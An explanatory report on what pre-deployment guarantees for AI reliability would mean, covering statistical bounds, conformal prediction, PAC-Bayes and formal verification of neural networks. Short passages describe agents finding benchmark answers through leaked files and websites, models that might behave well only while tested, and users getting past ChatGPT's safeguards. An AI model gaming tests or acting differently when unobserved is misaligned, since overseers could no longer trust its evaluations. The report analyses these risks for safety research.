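# Ex ante guarantees for AI system reliability: what they would mean and what groups outside the frontier companies have achieved

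## What is an ex ante guarantee for an AI system?

An ex ante guarantee for an AI system is a claim, justifiable before deployment, that the system will keep to a given property under given assumptions, either with certainty or with a bounded chance of failure. Older branches of engineering routinely work with such claims. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) presents as a model for AI. Developers of the leading AI models test them before release, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that this testing does not produce a rigorous figure for the chance of a serious failure.

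Few groups use the phrase "ex ante guarantee", and their own terms vary. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues write of "guaranteed safe AI". ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has referred to "quantitative safety guarantees"; in May 2026 the director of its programme, Nora Ammann, described the product as a "mathematical assurance toolkit" in *Safeguarded AI*. The nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) prefers "safe by design". University researchers such as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) discuss "safety guarantees" for machine-learning components, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA has written of "ex ante proof of trustworthiness" in connection with licensing. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, uses "trustworthy AI", which also covers measurement and human oversight.

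A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training automatically adjusts those settings until the function scores well on examples or rewards that the developers supply. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. Software uses these probabilities to compose an answer piece by piece. An agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly to carry out a task, such as editing files or moving money. Today it is usually a language model with tools and memory. Because a neural network's settings come from training, no programmer has written down the rules it follows, and an engineer cannot check them by reading the code.

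### The five parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has five parts: the system it covers, the property, the range of conditions, the strength and the assumptions. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The supplier claims that the agent and the shop's payment software together (the system) never refund more than the customer paid (the property), whatever the customer writes (the range of conditions). The supplier claims this with certainty (the strength), provided that the order database has the right prices (the assumption).

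This claim is easy to prove because the system includes the payment software as well as the agent. A programmer can add a few lines to the payment software that block any refund larger than the recorded price. The proof then doesn't depend on facts about the language model, so it still holds if the shop changes to another model. If the supplier had made the claim about the language model alone, someone would have to show that no message in any language could lead the model to request too large a refund.

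Changing the property can make a guarantee just as hard to establish. If the shop wants the agent never to pay a customer who isn't entitled to a refund, the few lines of code are no longer enough, because entitlement may depend on whether a vase really arrived broken. The range of conditions matters most when people have a reason to cheat. A guarantee for "whatever the customer writes" covers a fraudster who has spent a week studying the agent, while one for "messages like last year's" does not.

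Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow guarantees of three strengths: a proof that covers all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. A bound needs a unit, such as per refund or per month. If a supplier guarantees at most one wrong refund in 10,000, a shop that issues 20,000 refunds a month could see two wrong ones in an average month without any breach. An asymptotic guarantee, which holds only in the limit, is even less useful to the shop. A proof that the error rate approaches zero as the training data grow does not give an error rate for the version the shop is about to install.

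Cryptographers know this last distinction as the difference between asymptotic and concrete security, which Rogaway (2004) discusses in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*. Asymptotic security requires an attacker's advantage ε(n) to shrink faster than any inverse power of the key length n: for every c there is a threshold K such that ε(n) < n⁻ᶜ for all n > K. The definition puts no limit on K, so a bank cannot use it to determine whether a particular key is long enough. Concrete security gives a number for a particular scheme and attacker, and users decide whether that number is small enough. Rogaway adds that an experienced reader can usually extract concrete figures from an asymptotic proof, but someone has to do that work before the result can be applied to a given product.

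The guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold. If a clerk enters a price of £900 for a £90 kettle, the agent can overpay by £810 without violating the guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver's intervention. That record supports a low estimate of the failure rate on similar roads, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Researchers call this difference between test conditions and conditions in use *distribution shift*. A developer would normally present the guarantee and the evidence for its assumptions together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use.

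### ARIA's formula of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of ARIA's programme, put the desired guarantee into one line. In slightly simplified notation it is:

∀ C ∈ I:  P(trajectory is unsafe | C) ≤ p

Under an ex ante guarantee, for every plausible initial condition C in a family I, the probability of an unsafe trajectory, given C, is at most p. An initial condition is a state of the world in which the AI system might start work. A trajectory is the course of events that follows. The family I may be infinite, so no one can establish the guarantee by testing its members one at a time.

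The words "for every" in Dalrymple's condition mean that the limit on failures applies to each kind of customer separately. Suppose that one customer in a hundred is a practised fraudster, and that the refund agent wrongly pays half of the fraudsters and makes no errors with anyone else. Averaged over all customers, it fails in 0.5 per cent of conversations, which satisfies a limit of 1 per cent. But it does not meet Dalrymple's condition, because its chance of failure with a fraudster is 50 per cent. The stricter reading is also more prudent, since the share of fraudsters will rise once others learn that the agent can be cheated.

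Dalrymple contrasts the formula with the two usual checks on a new model. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and if they find nothing, the developer releases the model. These checks can prove that a fault exists, but a clean result gives little confidence, because users will write prompts that no tester tried and build the model into larger programs that no tester saw. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

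The formula is a target, and Dalrymple acknowledged that people commonly considered the standard impossible or impracticable. Whoever uses the formula must still make the hard choices about what its symbols stand for. A narrow family I makes the guarantee easy to prove but of little use. "Unsafe" also needs a definition. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that someone is harmed under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must stay below one in 10,000. To check such a condition, the prover needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Because the condition compares outcomes with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, it doesn't count harm from a blackout that an AI running a power grid fails to prevent if the blackout would have happened anyway.

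### Reliability, safety and alignment

Reliability means doing the specified task consistently. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, defines a component's reliability as the probability that its behaviour satisfies its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety means not causing harm, and Leveson treats it as a property of the whole system in its surroundings. In her example, every component of NASA's Mars Polar Lander worked as specified, but NASA lost the craft because of how the sensors in its landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines.

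The two qualities can conflict, since shutting a system down may be the safest response to a hazard but is also a failure to do the job. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that among the hundreds of software-related accidents she had examined over 40 years, she found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault, and she concludes that formal verification, a proof that a program meets its specification, would have prevented none of these accidents. This is one expert's reading of accident reports, and it doesn't cover security breaches, in which attackers do exploit ordinary programming errors. Her finding still has serious implications for guarantees, because a system proven to meet its specification will include every mistake in that specification.

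Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. They run each task several times, take the success rate s and compute (2s − 1)². An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so consistency alone doesn't show that an agent works. They define reliability more broadly than this report does, including bounded harm, but they keep harm out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. They leave alignment out of the study.

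Alignment means pursuing what people intend. Schmidt Sciences' agenda traces failures of alignment to two sources. One is misspecification, where the stated objective doesn't match the real intention. For example, a shop that rewards its agent for customer satisfaction may get an agent that refunds everybody. The other is underspecification, where several ways of behaving fit the training data equally well. If every fraud in the shop's records came from a new account, "refuse fraudsters" and "refuse new accounts" earn the same score in training, and the shop can't tell which rule its agent learned until an honest customer with a new account asks for a refund.

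None of the three qualities implies either of the others. An agent that turns down every request never overpays, but it does not do its job. Another agent may follow the written policy exactly and send a refund to a thief, because the policy requires using the bank account most recently on file and the thief changed it that morning. A third may have exactly the aim the shop intends and still misread one receipt in fifty.

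### Patching faults and designing them out

Advocates of guarantees often appeal to the history of aviation. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes "fly-fix-fly", in which investigators reconstruct the causes of an accident, engineers change the design, and the remedy eventually enters standards and regulations. This method helps prevent repeats of the same accident, but it failed the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, where even a first accident was unacceptable. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missiles entering service, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos. In one accident, the designers had planned the silo lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile but had not considered lowering it. The military retired the system because repairs would have cost too much. The Defense Department turned to "system safety", in which engineers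 look for hazards at the concept stage and remove them from the design.

RESI cites early aviation as a field that relied on fly-fix-fly until engineers could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them. But according to Leveson, civil aviation kept a careful form of fly-fix-fly alongside its design rules, and the combination works because airliners change slowly. When manufacturers introduced fly-by-wire controls and electronic cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so the missile programmes are a closer parallel than civil aviation, and the case for learning from accidents alone is weaker.

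Before 1982, Rogaway writes, the only reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. Red-teaming provides roughly the same kind of evidence about an AI model. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser (now a founder of RESI) and Silvio Micali defined what it means for an encrypted message to stay private, gave an encryption method, and proved that the method met the definition if a certain mathematical assumption held. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the general form of such definitions: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The definition limits what attackers can do but assumes nothing about their strategy, whereas a red team tries only the strategies its members think of.

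Encryption schemes could still fail after being proved secure. Katz and Lindell describe schemes installed on smart cards, where attackers worked out the secret key by measuring changes in the chip's power consumption. The proofs were sound, but the mathematical model did not include power consumption. Because the definition of security was precise, engineers could at least see which assumption had failed, and could either refine the definition or shield the hardware.

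The comparison with cryptography is weakest at the specification. A cipher has one simple job, yet Katz and Lindell's students regularly propose several wrong definitions of security before the right one. For example, if security means only that nobody can find the key, a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted counts as secure. Experts accept a one-sentence definition, that no attacker can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. Nobody has a comparable specification for an assistant that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and writes software. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness* lists specifications for complex, open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, made worse by the huge range of outputs that a generative model can produce. Cryptographers also build their schemes around mathematics that permits a proof, whereas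 a neural network has whatever structure training produces. It is still possible to write a short specification for one part of an assistant's conduct, such as the ceiling on the shop's refunds, though "treat customers fairly" is too vague to serve as one.

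## How much can testing and statistics guarantee?

A developer can test an AI system on a sample of cases and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. This limit is a statistical guarantee, valid if the sample represents the conditions of use. The method doesn't require access to the network's internal settings, so an outside group can apply it to any model a company sells.

### What a clean test record proves

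Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent through n conversations, drawn independently and at random from the kind it will meet, and finds no wrong refund. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make such a record very unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

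The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred clean conversations give a bound of about 3 per cent. To claim at most one wrong refund in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean conversations, and to claim at most one in a million, about 3 million. One failure among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

The 95 per cent figure describes the testing procedure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass a test of 30,000 without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. A developer who tests one version after another and releases the first to pass loses this protection. If 14 versions each fail once in 10,000 conversations, there is a better than even chance that at least one will pass.

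Someone also has to judge every conversation. At two minutes each, 30,000 conversations take a person 1,000 hours, and 3 million take more than 50 years of full-time work. A language model can do the judging faster, but if it overlooks half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to 6/n. Some researchers hope to avoid so much sampling by estimating the probability of rare failures from a network's internals.

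The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would fail about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

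Developers repair faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input dropped from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

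Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if testers know nothing about a program in advance and watch it run for t hours without failure, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

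These results don't rule out useful bounds for AI agents. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. They also calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could be shown to meet the same target with 1.3 years of testing. A refund agent falls somewhere between these two systems, and its developer can test thousands of copies in parallel. A bound of one failure in 10,000 conversations is achievable, and perhaps one in a million where a program can detect the failure, as with an overpayment. A bound of one in a billion would require 3 billion conversations without a failure.

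Better training may lower the true failure rate, but that doesn't make a very low rate any easier to confirm. The US National Academies judged in 2025 that the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 per cent safety is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Carchidi (2026) quotes this passage in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank.

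### Errors over many steps

If an agent completes each step of a task with a probability of 99.9 per cent and failures are independent, it completes a 20-step task with a probability of 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the probability of completing the whole task is about 82 per cent.

Even if the steps' failures are not independent, the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the 20 separate chances, which is 2 per cent. An agent that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better. To hold the whole task to one failure in 10,000 this way, the shop would need each step to fail at most once in 200,000 attempts. Confirming that would take 600,000 trials of each step without a failure. Testing complete tasks would take only 30,000 such trials, but the result would apply only to tasks of that kind.

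Independence matters when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the shop has two models check each refund, and each misses one error in 1,000, both will miss the same error only one time in a million, provided their misses are independent. Aircraft designers hoped for a similar gain from separately written programs that vote on each output. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that experiments with several versions of a program gave no support for assuming it. Two language models trained on much of the same text could easily miss the same errors, so the shop would have to test the pair together.

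### What agents score today

Current agents fail far more often than once in 10,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues first released the Princeton study of agent reliability in February 2026 and have since added newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

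Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

In the latest results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These figures replace lower ones in the preprint, where a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for consistency, which means between 16 and 23 per cent of its tasks had mixed results across the five attempts.

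The same agent is poor at telling its successes from its failures. When a random success was compared with a random failure, the agent had been more confident about the success only 54 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. Other agents reach up to 75 per cent. A shop that wants to send doubtful cases to a clerk therefore can't rely on this agent to pick them out.

Safety scores have improved more. The most accurate agent broke none of the study's rules in 99 per cent of tasks, as judged by another language model. On τ-bench, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

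In *New Paper*, a post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unattended agents in high-stakes work need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before inconsistency stops mattering. They concede that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100 per cent in three years, but they don't expect this to happen, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before. The update gives them some support, as Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, although both were more accurate. These results don't cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since.

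The benchmarks are also too small to confirm the reliability levels the researchers ask for. Five successes in five attempts at one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Even a perfect score on all 26 airline tasks would only bound the failure rate on new tasks of the same kind at about 11 per cent. Repeating those tasks doesn't help much, because it adds no new ones. Confirming 99.999 per cent reliability would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

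A score can also depend on details of the test that have nothing to do with the task. Carchidi reports an experiment in which researchers changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Replacing an exclamation mark with a question mark lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on one benchmark by 40 per cent. On another benchmark, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 45.6 per cent between the best and worst characters. In a different study, the same model's score on a mathematics test varied by up to 8 per cent across five clusters of graphics processors.

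Carchidi's examples come from 2025 studies, mostly of models that are now old. Newer models vary less. In Princeton's tests, agents kept between 76 and 96 per cent of their accuracy when researchers reworded the instructions. Still, a statistical guarantee has to name the prompt format, software and hardware as part of the system, and a supplier who changes any of them has to test again or show that the change makes no difference.

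### Conformal prediction

The 3/n rule gives a single failure rate for a whole system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a sample to decide how many possible answers a system should return in each case. The returned set is meant to contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

Consider a model that reads complaints and assigns a probability to each of four decisions: full refund, part refund, replacement or rejection. The shop accepts an error rate of 5 per cent and proceeds as follows:

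1. It collects 99 past complaints that played no part in training, with the right decision for each. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each complaint it calculates a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right decision. A high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its threshold. Say this is 0.88.
4. For a new complaint, it keeps every decision whose score is no higher than the threshold. Here, that means every decision with a probability of at least 12 per cent.

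A clear complaint might leave "full refund" as the only possible decision, which the software can carry out. If a complaint is unclear and three decisions remain possible, the shop would pass it to a clerk.

The 95th score is the right threshold because, when the score of the new complaint's right decision is ranked with the 99 old scores, it is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it ranks among the lowest 95, so the set contains the right decision with 95 per cent probability. For n examples and an error target α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

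The argument requires only one assumption about the data, that the 100 complaints would be equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition, called exchangeability, holds for independent draws from an unchanging source. The model doesn't have to be good, but a poor one produces large sets that leave most of the work to the clerk.

The promised 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. With 99 examples, the shop's own threshold has a 44 per cent chance of covering fewer than 95 per cent of future complaints, and a 2.5 per cent chance of covering fewer than 90 per cent. More examples reduce this variation.

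The guarantee is also an average over customers, so it does not meet ARIA's stricter condition. If fraudsters are rare, the sets could omit the right decision for all of them and the shop could still meet its target. The shop could calibrate separately for fraudsters, but it would need enough known fraud cases and a way to identify fraudsters before making each decision.

Free text is harder because nobody can list all the possible answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split an answer into separate claims and removed those in which the model's confidence fell below a threshold set by calibration. On question-answering and mathematics tasks, they could guarantee that what remained was correct 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while keeping most of the original text. Removing claims makes the answer shorter or vaguer,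 and an error rate of 10 to 20 per cent is still too high for an agent that moves money unsupervised.

A system can also decline tasks, and how many it must decline to reach a given accuracy depends on how well it predicts its own mistakes. If an agent is right on 80 per cent of tasks and needs to be right on 95 per cent of those it accepts, it has to decline at least 16 per cent, even if it can predict every failure. If its confidence doesn't help predict its mistakes, declining tasks doesn't raise its accuracy. The 54 per cent that Princeton measured for its most accurate agent is close to this second case.

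### PAC-Bayes bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The PAC-Bayes family of bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") treats the model as a random draw from a distribution Q over possible settings. It compares Q with a distribution P that the developer fixed before seeing the data. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, the following holds for every Q:

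error on new data ≤ error in training + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model away from the starting distribution. With a million examples, a divergence of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds about 7 percentage points to the training error. With a divergence of 10 million, it adds over 200 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, that bound is true of any model and is called *vacuous*. A non-vacuous bound rules out some error rates, for example by showing that the model does better than random guessing.

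Large networks have billions of settings, so a straightforward calculation usually gives a vacuous result. Researchers avoid this by showing that the trained model can be compressed into a short file, which keeps the divergence small. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). Later that year they obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed versions of models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion settings.

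These bounds limit the average error in predicting the next fragment of text from the same source as the training data. They show that the model has learned real regularities and hasn't just memorised examples, but they don't limit how often wrong refunds occur. They are also looser than an ordinary test, which would measure the error rate to within about 0.12 percentage points using a million fresh examples, compared with 7 points in the calculation above. For someone buying or licensing a finished model, PAC-Bayes adds little to a good test.

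### When the sample doesn't represent real use

All these bounds assume that the cases in the sample resemble those the system will meet. Distribution shift, a change in the mix of cases, breaks that assumption even when nobody intends harm. If a courier goes bankrupt, for example, 1 per cent of this month's messages might be of a kind that the shop never tested. If the system fails on all of them, a proven failure rate of one in 10,000 could rise to about one in 100.

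Many such failures may also happen at once. Carchidi describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and the company halted operations for the day. A million separate journeys on ordinary days would have shown little about how the cars would behave together during a power cut.

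For general-purpose agents, it is hard even to define what the test sample should represent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering relies on a known distribution of demands, whereas an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. Its environment also keeps changing as others update their software. A supplier can narrow the task, for example to handling refunds for one shop, until the distribution is stable enough to sample, but the guarantee then covers only that task.

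Adversaries cause a different kind of failure because they choose their messages after seeing how the agent behaves. A sentence that makes the agent pay out regardless of what the order says might occur in only one honest message in ten million, so a test of 3 million random messages would probably miss it. If a fraudster discovers the sentence and posts it online, others can use it every day, and the agent will fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out of their measurements. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input and takes a vote among the results, can give a statistical guarantee against a limited range of hostile changes to that input.

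The sampling assumption can fail even with realistic test cases if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more passing results. Training could produce similar behaviour in an AI model that can recognise a test, without anyone deliberately programming it.

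Tests often contain clues that would let an agent recognise them. When Princeton's researchers audited their own GAIA tests, they found that folder names revealed the name of the benchmark. The task folder also held the correct answer, and in many cases agents had gone straight to websites that published the answers. The researchers closed these routes and did not report that agents had behaved more safely because they recognised the test. But the audit shows how hard it is to hide a test from a system that can read files and search the web.

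The shop could give the agent real customer messages and have a clerk make the actual payments during the trial. This removes most of the clues in the messages, but the agent might still notice that its payments never go through. A model that behaves well only until it controls real money would also pass the trial.

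## Can a trained neural network be proved to behave correctly?

A proof about a trained network would cover inputs that no tester tried, and it would hold even if the system could recognise when it was being tested. Such a proof is possible in principle because the network's settings are fixed, known numbers, and software computes the output from the input by ordinary arithmetic.

The developer chooses a region X of inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. For a network f, the verifier then has to establish:

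for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Verifiers usually search X for a counterexample, and showing that X contains none proves the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Researchers most often study local robustness. They take a photograph that the network correctly classifies as, say, a cat, and ask whether the answer stays "cat" when every pixel value may change by up to a small amount ε.

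### Bounds for a network with two inputs

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

Bound propagation carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which bounds each operation separately. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second term, and adding the two ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. This bound is sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside it, but it is loose. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. Interval arithmetic can't rule out this impossible case because it ignores the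 connection between the two terms.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tight bound. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

Verifiers automate this with a method called *branch and bound*. The software computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose, it picks a ReLU whose input could still have either sign, splits the problem on that sign, and computes new bounds for each half. It continues until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time.

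Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A method called CROWN replaces each undecided ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applied to both terms, it gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the property without any split, because CROWN expresses every bound in terms of the original inputs, which cancel here. The line is still too high in the middle of the range. Where x₁ = x₂, the true output is 0 but the bound is 1.

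Such gaps build up from layer to layer in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic. The final bounds hardly changed in a two-layer network but moved by more than 700 in a six-layer one. The wider bounds remained sound but were of little practical use.

### What NP-completeness implies

Each split can double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. They did this by translating 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into questions about networks. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a given list of conditions. An algorithm that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

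The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and a developer may be able to train one that is. The theorem also doesn't rule out incomplete methods such as CROWN without splitting, which run fast but sometimes return "unknown".

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof that no counterexample exists can be harder to check, because it may list millions of branches and there is no known general way to shorten it. A buyer who wants to rely on the proof must therefore check a very long argument or trust the software that produced it.

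### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 settings. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories, such as turning left. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of physical situations, while local robustness covers only inputs close to one example.

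Some properties apply to all 45 networks and others to only one, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Three hundred ReLUs allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs, but good bounds eliminate almost all of them at once.

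Even proofs of all ten properties wouldn't show that the aircraft avoid each other. That also depends on how the aircraft move after receiving the advice, so proving it would require a model of the environment.

### The tools and their annual competition

A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading academic tool. It combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound, adjusts the slopes of the bounds to tighten them, and processes thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. The second version of Marabou, the successor to Katz's original program, instead adds up the amounts by which a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations and tries to reduce the total to zero. This turns a search through separate cases into a continuous optimisation problem.

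VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. The organisers run each entry on cloud computers of equal cost. They award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. The time limits for a set of problems normally total at most six hours. Alpha-beta-CROWN won from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026, when Marabou did not take part.

In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). Almost a third of these problems concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 settings. Without them, the share falls to 91 per cent. The table shows the tool's results on eight of the 24 problem sets, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

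| Task | Settings in each network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
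| Running a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't predict how well a tool would do on a new network. Entrants vote on which problem sets belong in the main track, and the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed several of those sets. Some proposers also removed the easy problems beforehand, which lowers the scores. A problem counts as solved even if the tool disproves the property, and no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

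Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained to keep the same answer when every pixel value can change slightly. For changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, the network with the highest certified accuracy classifies 84 per cent of test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable for 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best figures are about 58 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the same images correctly, but without any such proof.

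The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, and this set was unlikely to expose a false proof because its proposers had removed problems with known counterexamples.

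Vibecheck came second overall and had no answers marked wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude to write the code. Few buyers would accept a safety proof just because software of this kind reported one. The organisers hope eventually to require every positive result to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

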